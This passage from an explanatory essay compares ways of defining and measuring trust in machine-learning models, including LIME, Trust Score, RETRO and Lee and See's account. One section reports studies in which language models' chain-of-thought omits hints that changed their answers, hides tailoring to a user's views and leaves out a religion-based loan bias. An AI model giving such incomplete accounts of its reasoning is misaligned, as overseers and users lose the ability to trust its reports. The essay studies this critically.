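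TOKI first gathers the words that explanations pick out in correctly classified training texts. It groups them by meaning and keeps the groups closest to the name of the class as keywords. For a new prediction, it treats a word as related to the class if the most similar word it has gathered is a keyword. It then adds up the weights in the explanation, and the reasoning is plausible if

$$\sum_{\text{related words}} s_i \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{unrelated words}} s_i ,$$

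where $s_i$ is the weight of word $i$. This can be stricter than the removal test. In the invented post containing "atheists", the header words contribute 0.45 towards atheism and the related words at most 0.40, so the prediction would fail here after passing there. Two researchers can share the feature-based definition and still disagree about a particular prediction, because the definition does not say how much influence an unreasonable feature may have.

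Tung and colleagues compared TOKI's verdicts with labels based on human judgement for about 8,000 predictions from five sources. When TOKI used LIME's explanations, its verdicts matched 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the source. These figures make TOKI look more effective than it was, because most of the predictions were trustworthy. Among reports of software problems, 2,187 of 2,232 were, so a program that labelled every prediction trustworthy would have been right 98% of the time. A better measure is the share of untrustworthy predictions that TOKI identified, which was between 64% and 78%. A rule that used only the model's confidence identified between 11% and 73%.

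The labels record which words people find sensible. For most of the 8,000 predictions, the labels came from comparing the explanation with words that people had marked as the reason for the right answer. TOKI's score therefore measures how well a program can imitate a human judge, not whether the judge can tell which classifiers will stay accurate on new text. Tung and colleagues give an example of why human judgments might predict that accuracy. A classifier correctly called a product review negative, but mostly because of words such as "back", "the" and "through". When they deleted some of those words, it called the review positive, although "too slow" and "give up" were still there.

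### The argument in four premises

The two readings of the feature-based definition can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model recognizes wolves by the snow around them, and people will only ever use it where every wolf stands in snow and no husky does. If trustworthiness *is* the use of sensible features, the model is untrustworthy even there. If sensible features are only *evidence* that a model will work, the model may be trustworthy there, because snow distinguishes the wolves from the huskies.

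Ribeiro and colleagues mostly seem to treat sensible features as evidence, since they checked the crowd workers' choices against accuracy on new web pages. On this reading, a person who looks at an explanation and decides to trust the model needs four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful, so the features it lists are the ones the model uses.
2. The judge knows which features will carry over to the place of use.
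3. A model that uses those features will perform well there.
4. Performance is what the person needs from the model.

Any of the four claims can be false, and the LIME paper gives more evidence for some than for others. It supports the first with a test on interpretable classifiers, in which LIME found over 90% of the features that mattered to the classifiers.

The main evidence for the second premise is that the crowd workers agreed on most of the words to delete, and deleting them improved the classifier. But the premise requires the judge to know where the classifier will be used, as well as the subject. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that one useful pattern the newsgroups classifier learned was "god" with a small g, which is more common in the atheism group. A judge who knew a lot about theology but nothing about how people write online might have deleted it.

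The cleaned classifier's results only partly support the third premise. Removing the suspicious words raised its accuracy on the web pages from 57.3% to 69.0%, but it still misclassified nearly a third of them.

Ribeiro and colleagues qualify the fourth premise themselves. They say that users need a model to perform well "according to the metrics of interest", which may not include accuracy. They give the example of an article recommendation system, whose developers might prefer a less accurate model that gives little weight to features of clickbait, because clickbait could drive readers away even when the model correctly predicts that they will click on it.

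## When sensible-looking features and trustworthy behaviour come apart

Sensible features make a model worth trusting only if the explanation faithfully shows which features the model uses, the person judging those features can tell good ones from bad, the model performs well because it uses the good ones, and good performance is all the user needs. Researchers have documented cases where these conditions fail.

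### A misleading explanation of a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could persuade people to trust a model they would reject if they saw how it worked. The model predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court, and most wanted it to leave out race and gender.

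The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two facts the students favoured, and was right in 83% of held-out cases. The model was a short set of if-then rules, so people could read it directly as well as read explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw either the rules or one of three explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
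|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations gave the same prediction as the model in 97% to 99% of held-out cases. This agreement, called fidelity, is weaker than faithfulness. If two features always have the same value in the data, the model could use one while the explanation names the other, and their predictions would still match in every case. The difference would show only when someone changed one feature without changing the other. Real features are rarely so closely linked, but a model can often predict race from something like a postcode.

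Each group had about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 9% and 88%. The researchers designed the explanations to mislead, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary explanations mislead people. They also assume the feature-based definition by counting the model as untrustworthy because students rejected it after seeing its rules.

One remedy is to let people ask questions about the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool that could show, for example, how the model treats defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample, and users still have to think to ask about race.

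### Language models' stated reasons

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader can check this reasoning much as the doctor checked the flu list, provided it includes whatever affected the answer. To test whether it does, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably affected its answer, and the reasoning should mention it.

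Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. These rates depend partly on the scoring method, since three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer, and someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint in 67.2% of them. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases where the final answer did not, and neither acknowledged it in the other 11.8%.

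Models that act as agents can pick up hints through tools, for instance by reading a user's email, and they may be less likely to disclose the influence of these hints than of hints in the user's own message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's views, then asked about topics such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Every model stated this less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. However, only about half the answers took the user's side, so some may have matched it by coincidence, in which case there was no tailoring to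 report.

Models also leave out what influenced their decisions in tasks less artificial than those with planted hints, such as judging applications for jobs, loans and university places. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,500 loan applications, the difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, yet cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, although the ratio was identical.

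A loan officer who read either response would probably find it reasonable, because lenders ought to consider debt. The effect is small, and some decisions may have changed by chance, but chance would not consistently favour one group. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports something similar for factual questions. When models other than GPT-4o gave opposite answers to the same question, their reasoning usually stayed much the same until the end, so the shared part can't have decided which answer they gave.

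Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, offer the best reply. They argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. When they replaced reasoning that didn't mention a hint with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many of their tests, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it omitted the hint. They also had models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints placed in metadata or formatting.

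The point about the word "unfaithful" is fair, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust a model. If the chance $p$ of mentioning the hint is the same on every attempt, then $1-(1-p)^{16} = 0.9$ gives $p$ of about 0.13, and a user normally reads only one attempt. An explanation that leaves out the one unacceptable feature can mislead people whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

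A more direct check is to change the input and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this for thousands of odd behaviours. In one, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake. The team judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the results of such edits. An AI agent that used three tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted these results no better than one that saw only the conversation. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide something.

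### Judges who do not know what to look for

A faithful explanation is useful only to someone who can recognize a bad feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures containing a planted clue, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a classifier had learned the clue, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes. They counted the classifier as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the clue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

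They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group that the classifier might use a spurious clue and told the other group nothing. Some people saw a heat map of the important pixels, which is a feature attribution. Some saw how strongly the classifier responded to named concepts, some saw which training images had most affected its prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

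| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

People who had no warning didn't reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only people who saw named concepts rejected it, and that method requires someone to name the suspect concept in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't already suspect the clue. This seems a little too strong, because unwarned people who saw heat maps or concepts rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one. Their rating was still middling, though, and may not stop anyone from deploying the model.

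The husky experiment gave a more hopeful result, but snow is easy to suspect, and 12 of the 27 students had mentioned it or the background before they saw any explanation. A less visible clue, such as a blurred background, is harder to detect. When Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps directly, without human judges, the maps did not reliably show that a classifier was using such a background, even though the researchers knew where to look. The maps also wrongly marked the hospital tag for classifiers that did not use it.

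*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unsuspected correlations, and it proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

Laypeople may have no view about what would be a good reason for a prediction. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a model that predicts a higher risk of dying from pneumonia when a blood measurement called BUN is above 50. This makes sense to a doctor, because a high BUN may indicate kidney damage or heart failure. Someone who has never heard of BUN can't say whether a high value should raise the risk, lower it or make no difference. Explanations can still help such a person notice that a model relies on a watermark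 or an email header, but anyone would recognize that as a fault.

Experts can be wrong too, although the evidence here is mild. For the same pneumonia data, doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. With exact ages, the model's risk estimate jumped at 67 and again at 86, but the doctors' ranges hid these jumps because they fell within 64–68 and 84–88. The researchers suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, while the jump at 86 may not be real. A doctor inspecting the model might reasonably have smoothed out both and lost some accuracy. But the doctors had already accepted age as a feature and misjudged only the shape of its effect, so this is weaker evidence than a case where experts dismissed a useful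 feature altogether.

### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

The asthma pattern that Lipton described comes from the same pneumonia data, and is probably the best-known case of a model learning the wrong thing from a sensible feature. In the 1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the data, which covered 14,199 hospital patients. Before anyone trained a model, the project's medical team chose 47 attributes, including asthma, as the most likely to help predict death.

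One of the project's programs then learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls asking the doctors about this. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. They reasoned that patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and that hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some to intensive care. The earlier paper by Caruana and colleagues states the intensive care explanation as fact, though it seems to have begun as the doctors' informed guess.

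The records could show how often patients with asthma died under the care they usually received:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual hospital care}).$$

To decide whom to send home, a doctor needs a different probability:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, treated at home}).$$

A patient's risk may be much higher as an outpatient than in hospital, and the records contained no information about outpatient risk because every patient in them had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues warn that any model trained on these records assumes that low-risk patients would do no worse as outpatients. A careful reader of the data's description could therefore have anticipated the problem without looking at any features.

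The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. They could have corrected the network's treatment of asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that people can read and edit. Leaving aside some terms for pairs of features, it has the form

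$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the amount that feature $j$ adds or subtracts. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. If asthma contributed −0.3 (an invented figure), a patient otherwise at that level would have a risk of 7.6%. Changing the contribution to +0.3 would make it 13%. An expert can make such a change by hand, or delete the term. This model was slightly more accurate than the less readable ones that the researchers trained for comparison. It also lowered the risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons, and nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s.

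A defender of the feature-based definition can reasonably reply that a sensible feature must also push the prediction in a sensible direction. LIME's weights have signs, so they can show that a model treats asthma as lowering risk, which would make most readers suspicious. In that respect, the case favours inspecting explanations.

But whether a model should treat asthma as lowering the risk of death depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care should use the pattern, because patients with asthma do die less often under that care. If a doctor reversed the pattern to match medical knowledge, the insurer's forecasts would get worse. Anyone judging the model therefore has to know whether asthma is dangerous, how the data arose, and what decision the model will inform.

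### Needs other than performance

Some users need a model to be fair as well as accurate, and a model can be unfair even when all its features look acceptable. If developers remove race from a bail model, its features will look better, but it may use postcode and other facts to much the same effect. Caruana recommends keeping race and gender in the training data so that an expert can see what the model has learned from them and edit it out. A judge who looked only at the features could reject this model before the edit and accept the one that uses postcode in place of race.

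A model that uses sensible-looking features can also have privacy and security problems. A pneumonia classifier might rely on the right part of the lung and still allow an outsider to recover details of the patients it was trained on. Someone might also be able to change its answer by altering an X-ray in ways a doctor would not see. An explanation of an ordinary prediction does not test for either problem, so a hospital would need to test for them separately.

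### Inspection as a way of finding faults

Many explainable AI researchers could accept all of this and reply that they inspect features to find faults, and never meant sensible features to be a full definition of trustworthiness. Ribeiro and colleagues never state that definition. Even severe critics such as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues grant that explanation tools are useful for debugging, although their paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for the field to move away from explaining opaque models to win users' trust. The asthma rule and the newsgroups classifier both support the view that these tools help with debugging.

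If, as this defence holds, inspection is only a search for faults, then finding none does not show that a model is trustworthy, any more than a clear X-ray shows that a patient is healthy. Ribeiro and colleagues claimed more for inspection when they wrote that a sensible explanation of the guitar picture enhances trust in the network.

How much a judge can infer about a model from its features depends on the chance $d$ that she sees a suspicious feature when the model is faulty and the chance $f$ that she sees one when it is sound. Seeing a suspicious feature multiplies the odds that the model is faulty by $d/f$, and seeing none multiplies them by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. The table applies this to a model that has an even chance of being faulty before she looks, using invented values for $d$ and $f$.

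| | Chance of a fault if she sees a suspicious feature | Chance of a fault if she sees none |
|---|---|---|
| $d = 0.40$, $f = 0.05$ | 89% | 39% |
| $d = 0.40$, $f = 0.30$ | 57% | 46% |
| $d = 0.95$, $f = 0.05$ | 95% | 5% |

The top row is probably closest to what usually happens when an explanation is reasonably faithful. Judges miss many faults, especially ones they do not suspect, but they rarely have reason to object to a sound model. Bad reasons are therefore strong evidence against a model, while good-looking reasons are only weak evidence for it. Good-looking reasons would be equally strong evidence only if judges caught nearly every fault, and the experiments with unwarned users suggest they do not.

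Even bad reasons are much weaker evidence against a model if false alarms are common, as in the middle row. The heat maps that marked an unused hospital tag show that false alarms can happen. A developer who sees a suspicious feature should therefore change it and run the model again before rejecting the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the parameter names.

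## Trustworthiness as agreement with the training data

De Bie and colleagues call a prediction trustworthy if it is reasonable in light of the training data. Someone can judge this without asking whether the reasons for the prediction make sense. For example, if a classifier says that a patient has pneumonia, the prediction fits past experience if most patients in the training data with similar records had pneumonia, but it may be wrong if most of them were healthy. De Bie and colleagues took the idea from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which proposed the Trust Score as a way to measure it.

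Applying this definition requires the labelled training data and a measure of how similar two cases are, but not an explanation, an expert or the right answer for the new case. It is used to judge one prediction at a time, not the model as a whole.

### The Trust Score

The Trust Score treats each case as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, so that similar cases lie close together. It first removes outliers from each class. For every training example, the method finds the smallest sphere around it that contains $k$ examples of the same class, and it drops the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the largest spheres. This keeps one mislabelled X-ray from making healthy patients nearby look like pneumonia cases. Jiang and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and chose $\alpha$ by trying several values on the training data.

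The second step is to measure two distances from the new case: one to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and one to the nearest remaining example of any other class. The score is their ratio:

$$\xi = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}} .$$

Suppose a new X-ray is at distance 2 from the nearest pneumonia case and 6 from the nearest healthy one. If the classifier predicts pneumonia, the score is 6/2 = 3. If it predicts healthy, the score is 2/6, or about 0.33. Two classifiers that make the same prediction get the same score, even if they use different features, as long as the distances are measured in the same space.

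Jiang and colleagues proved a guarantee about the score. It assumes that when a case is closer to one class than to another by a large enough margin $\gamma$, the closer class is also the more likely one. Leaving out a correction that shrinks as the training set grows, the result is

$$\xi < 1-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \neq h^*(x), \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\xi} < 1-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h^*(x),$$

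where $h(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $h^*(x)$ is the answer of the best possible classifier, which always picks the likeliest class. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, a score below 0.8 means that the two disagree and a score above 1.25 means that they agree. Scores in between settle nothing.

A prediction can agree with the best possible classifier and still be wrong. If 60% of patients with a certain record have pneumonia, the best possible classifier predicts pneumonia for every patient with that record and is wrong about 40% of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore say the theorem guarantees only that the score can detect "an unreasonable decision", not that it can predict errors.

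### Where the score weakens

The guarantee requires far more data as the number of dimensions $D$ grows. Halving the theorem's bound on the error in locating a class takes at least $4^D$ times as many examples, which is 16 times as many for two dimensions and about a million times as many for ten. Jiang and colleagues also proved a version for examples that lie on or near a surface with fewer dimensions, in which the amount of data required depends on that smaller number instead of $D$.

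Their experiments showed a similar pattern. On five small benchmark datasets, with three kinds of classifier, the score distinguished right from wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. With images it gave little or no improvement, and they call the result on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, "essentially a negative result".

Later results on images are mixed. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on ten classes of photographs and tested how well several scores separated its errors from its correct answers. The network's confidence had an AUC of 0.923, while distance from the centre of the predicted class, a cruder measure than the Trust Score, had 0.822. Adding the distance to two confidence measures lowered their combined AUC from 0.924 to 0.881. This was one dataset and one training run, but *When Does Perturbation Consistency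 Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that careful evaluations have rarely found elaborate scores better than simple confidence at detecting errors.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had more success in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, possibly because they measured similarity with a second network. Their classifier compares an image with the written names of the classes. The second network then compares the image with an average of 16 training images from the predicted class. The mean AUC for detecting errors over ten datasets was 0.822 with confidence alone, 0.772 with similarity alone and 0.870 with both. Agreement with the training data seems to work better when it is added to confidence than when it replaces it.

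Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) also combine confidence with the Trust Score, in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*. Their method gives each image a set of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and uses the two scores to decide which images need a larger set. On the ImageNet photograph collection, they grouped images by these scores and measured how far each group was from 90%. The average gap fell from 6.4 to 4.4 percentage points, but the average set grew from about 4 labels to 22.

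### RETRO, a version for numbers

De Bie and colleagues adapted the idea to regression, in which a model predicts a number such as a store's sales. They worked with a large retailer based in the Netherlands, where staff hesitated to adopt complex models because it would be harder to see when the models were making mistakes. The method, RETRO, has five steps:

1. Remove the tenth of the training examples on which the model's errors are largest.
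2. If there are more than 15 features, train a small neural network to compress them to about 10.
3. Find the $K$ remaining examples nearest to the new case.
4. Compute $d_1$, the average distance to these neighbours, and $d_2$, the difference between the predicted value and the neighbours' average true value.
5. Combine them as $R = -(\beta d_1 + (1-\beta)d_2)$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of each part and is normally 0.5.

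Unlike the Trust Score's filter, which ignores the classifier, RETRO's first step removes the cases that the classifier handles badly. A new case of that kind will therefore have only distant neighbours and a low score.

In this invented example, an analyst rescales floor area, advertising and sales to run from 0 to 1. A new store's three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so $d_1$ is 0.2. Their sales are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.5. If the model predicts 0.6 for the new store, $d_2$ is 0.1 and $R$ is −0.15. The best possible $R$ is 0, and there is no lower limit, so de Bie and colleagues suggest rescaling $R$ by the lowest and highest scores in the training set. The last column assumes these scores are −0.45 and −0.05.

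| New store | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $R$ | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary store, predicted sales 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary store, predicted sales 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.30 | 0.38 |
| Very large store, predicted sales 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.25 |

The second and third stores score badly for different reasons, which the score alone does not show. De Bie and colleagues therefore add a plot, called VIZ, with one vertical axis for each feature and one for sales. Each store is a line across the axes, red for the new store and blue for its neighbours. In one of their examples, the plot shows that the new store is much larger than its neighbours and spends more on advertising. An analyst can see that the prediction is doubtful and that true sales are probably higher than predicted.

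### How well RETRO worked

The team tested RETRO on 13 datasets with nine models each, or 117 settings. They chose the models and data to produce three kinds of failure: models that fit their training data too closely, models too simple for the task, and test data unlike the training data. In every setting, the score tended to be lower where the error was larger. The mean correlation was −0.561, leaving out one setting in which the model did not fail as intended. The score therefore accounts for about 31% of the variation in error, which makes it useful as a warning but a poor guide to any one prediction.

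Some of the tests may have favoured the method, but any advantage was modest. For ten of the datasets, the researchers made the test data unusual by pushing important features beyond their normal range, which directly increases $d_1$. The other three had more natural differences, such as training on white wines and testing on red. The published figures average −0.47 for the natural differences and −0.53 for the artificial ones.

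RETRO worked less well for models built from decision trees, with mean correlations between −0.39 and −0.47, against −0.52 to −0.90 for the others. A tree can predict only values based on its training data, so $d_2$ is never very large and the score depends mostly on $d_1$. Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, count two cases as similar if many trees sort them into the same final group. For classification, one of their scores is the share of similar training cases that the model got right. Over 72 datasets, this score averaged 0.932 on a measure where 1 is best, barely better than the 0.929 for the gap between the model's two highest class probabilities.

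De Bie and colleagues also showed VIZ plots to 41 data scientists and analysts at the retailer. Given two plots without their scores, between 93% and 98% of participants, depending on the pair, picked the prediction with the higher RETRO score, which the study counted as more trustworthy. When asked why a prediction was or was not trustworthy, between 68% and 83% gave the expected reason. These results show that analysts can read the plot, but not that they can use it to spot wrong forecasts. Most participants (88%) agreed that the plot let them judge when to trust a prediction, but only 34% said that it gave them all the information they needed.

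### Why a trustworthy prediction can be wrong

De Bie and colleagues distinguish a prediction's trustworthiness from its correctness. Checking whether a forecast of next month's sales is correct, for example, requires sales figures that don't exist yet, whereas assessing its trustworthiness, in their sense, requires only the training data. They expected trustworthy predictions to be more accurate, and they could test this because they had defined trustworthiness and correctness separately.

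Suppose the very large store really will sell 0.9, and a better model predicts that. Its neighbours still average 0.5, so $d_2$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and $R$ falls from −0.35 to −0.50. The correct forecast gets a lower score than the wrong one because it differs more from past cases.

Some analysts may have missed this distinction. In the user study, 63% agreed that the plot showed how accurate the prediction was, although the plot contains no information about the true value.

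### The husky in the snow

Agreement with the training data can also conflict with the feature-based definition. In the husky experiment's training photographs, only the wolves stood in snow, so a new photograph of a husky in snow may be closer to the wolves, say at distance 2 from the nearest wolf and 6 from the nearest husky. A classifier that uses the snow will predict "wolf" and get a Trust Score of 3, while one that uses the animal's features will correctly predict "husky" and get 0.33. The feature-based definition would favour the second classifier.

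Jiang and colleagues' guarantee does not help here because it concerns new cases from the same source as the training data, where snow does indicate a wolf. Using the model's confidence instead may not help either. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) argues that spurious correlations in training text lead language models to make confident, consistent errors that standard detectors miss.

The result depends on the space used to measure distance. Two snowy photographs may be close when compared pixel by pixel, whatever animal is in them. In a space that mainly represents the animal's shape, the husky would be near other huskies and the scores would be reversed. Jiang and colleagues say the choice of space matters, although they saw little difference between the layers of their own image networks.

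The nearest evidence comes from tests on images that share a background with the training data but belong to none of its classes. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained a network on pictures in which water birds mostly appeared over water and land birds over land. They used a distance score to reject unfamiliar images and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary bird pictures. That threshold also accepted 69% of pictures of land or water with no bird, but under 1% of unrelated pictures.

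Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) got much better results on bird pictures in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used a network that other researchers had trained on general images to measure the distance to the nearest training pictures, and this distance detected empty backgrounds with an AUC of 0.986. Training the network further on the biased bird pictures generally made detection worse. But a general network doesn't always work well. On portraits where hair colour correlated with gender, the same method detected bald men, who belonged to neither hair-colour class, with an AUC of only 0.545.

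Measuring distance between explanations would probably make the husky problem worse. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) compared cases by their Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution, and found that neighbours chosen this way more often shared the model's predicted class. A classifier that relies on snow would label both a wolf in snow and a husky in snow "wolf" because of the snow, so the two photographs would have similar Shapley values and be close together.

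The newsgroups classifier would probably score well under this definition, at least on newsgroup posts. If distance depends on which words two posts share, "Posting" in the header of a held-out post brings it closer to the atheism examples and raises the score of the prediction "atheism". A good score would be reasonable for held-out posts, because the classifier was right about most of them despite its odd features.

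The classifier did much worse on web pages, and it is harder to predict how the two methods would rate its predictions there. A page without a newsgroup header may be far from every training post, and RETRO's $d_1$ would reflect that. The Trust Score might not, because it is a ratio of distances, so distances of 20 and 10 give the same score as distances of 2 and 1.

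## Trust as an attitude: Lee and See's account

Using sensible features and agreeing with the training data are properties of a model or its predictions, so neither can show whether a doctor trusts her pneumonia classifier too much. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), began with the person, because they wanted to explain why people use machines badly. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

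Lee and See use "misuse" for a failure close to over-reliance and "disuse" for one close to under-reliance. They use "automation" to mean any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, so the term includes classifiers.

### The definition

For Lee and See, trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals", and it arises only where there is uncertainty and vulnerability.

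An agent is a person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. The goal is the trusting person's own, and Lee and See say that trust is relevant only if she depends on the agent for something she wants. Uncertainty means that she doesn't know whether the agent will succeed, and vulnerability means that she has something to lose if it fails.

The doctor's goal is to treat the patients who have pneumonia. She cannot tell from the classifier's output alone whether it is right, and if it misses a case, the patient may die. If she ran the same classifier on old X-rays as a classroom exercise, she might judge its accuracy, but she would not need to trust it.

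Researchers who adopt the definition do not always create the situation it requires. Ashoori and Weisz (2019) chose it for *In AI We Trust?* because people can rate their attitudes to hypothetical cases. Their 320 participants read descriptions of AI systems that helped set a prison sentence or plan meals. They gave higher trust ratings when the model was interpretable and when they could learn how developers had trained and tested it. But the systems' decisions did not affect the participants, so it is doubtful that they were vulnerable in Lee and See's sense.

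### From belief to behaviour

The definition was meant to settle a disagreement. Some earlier authors had called trust an expectation, such as the expectation that other people will keep their word. Others had called it an intention, such as a willingness to depend on a business partner, and a few had identified it with the state of risk that follows from acting. Lee and See adopted a framework from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which these are steps in a sequence:

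$$\text{belief} \;\rightarrow\; \text{attitude} \;\rightarrow\; \text{intention} \;\rightarrow\; \text{behaviour}$$

The doctor may believe, based on a published test, that the classifier is right nine times out of ten. This and other beliefs give her a favourable attitude towards it, which is trust. She then forms an intention to follow it in this afternoon's clinic. If nothing prevents her, she follows it, which is reliance.

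The wording of the definition blurs the step from belief to attitude, because an attitude *that* something will happen is hard to tell from a belief that it will. Elsewhere, Lee and See describe an attitude as an evaluation of beliefs that involves feeling. The definition does not mention feeling, so a researcher who reads only the definition could easily measure a belief instead of an attitude.

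Since two steps separate trust from reliance, other factors can change whether a person relies on a machine while her trust stays the same. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload matters too. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who only had to monitor an automated system noticed almost all of its failures, while people with other tasks noticed fewer. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. One explanation is that the busier people trusted the system too much. Another is that they sensibly divided their attention, in which case their trust need not have changed.

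Self-confidence also affects reliance. Operators tend to take manual control when they are confident in themselves and do not much trust the machine. Suppose the doctor's trust in the classifier is 70 out of 100 and her confidence in her own reading is 80. She will probably go by her own reading. If she moves to a children's ward, where her self-confidence is only 60, she may start to follow the classifier even though her trust in it has not changed. Self-confidence can be misplaced. In one study, participants were more confident in their own ability than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

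An explanation could affect reliance in these indirect ways. If it takes a minute to read, a busy doctor may stop consulting the classifier, and if it reminds her what pneumonia looks like, she may feel more confident in her own diagnosis. A researcher who saw only that reliance had fallen would not know whether trust had fallen too.

### Willingness to be vulnerable

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, put trust one step later in the sequence. They define it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party.

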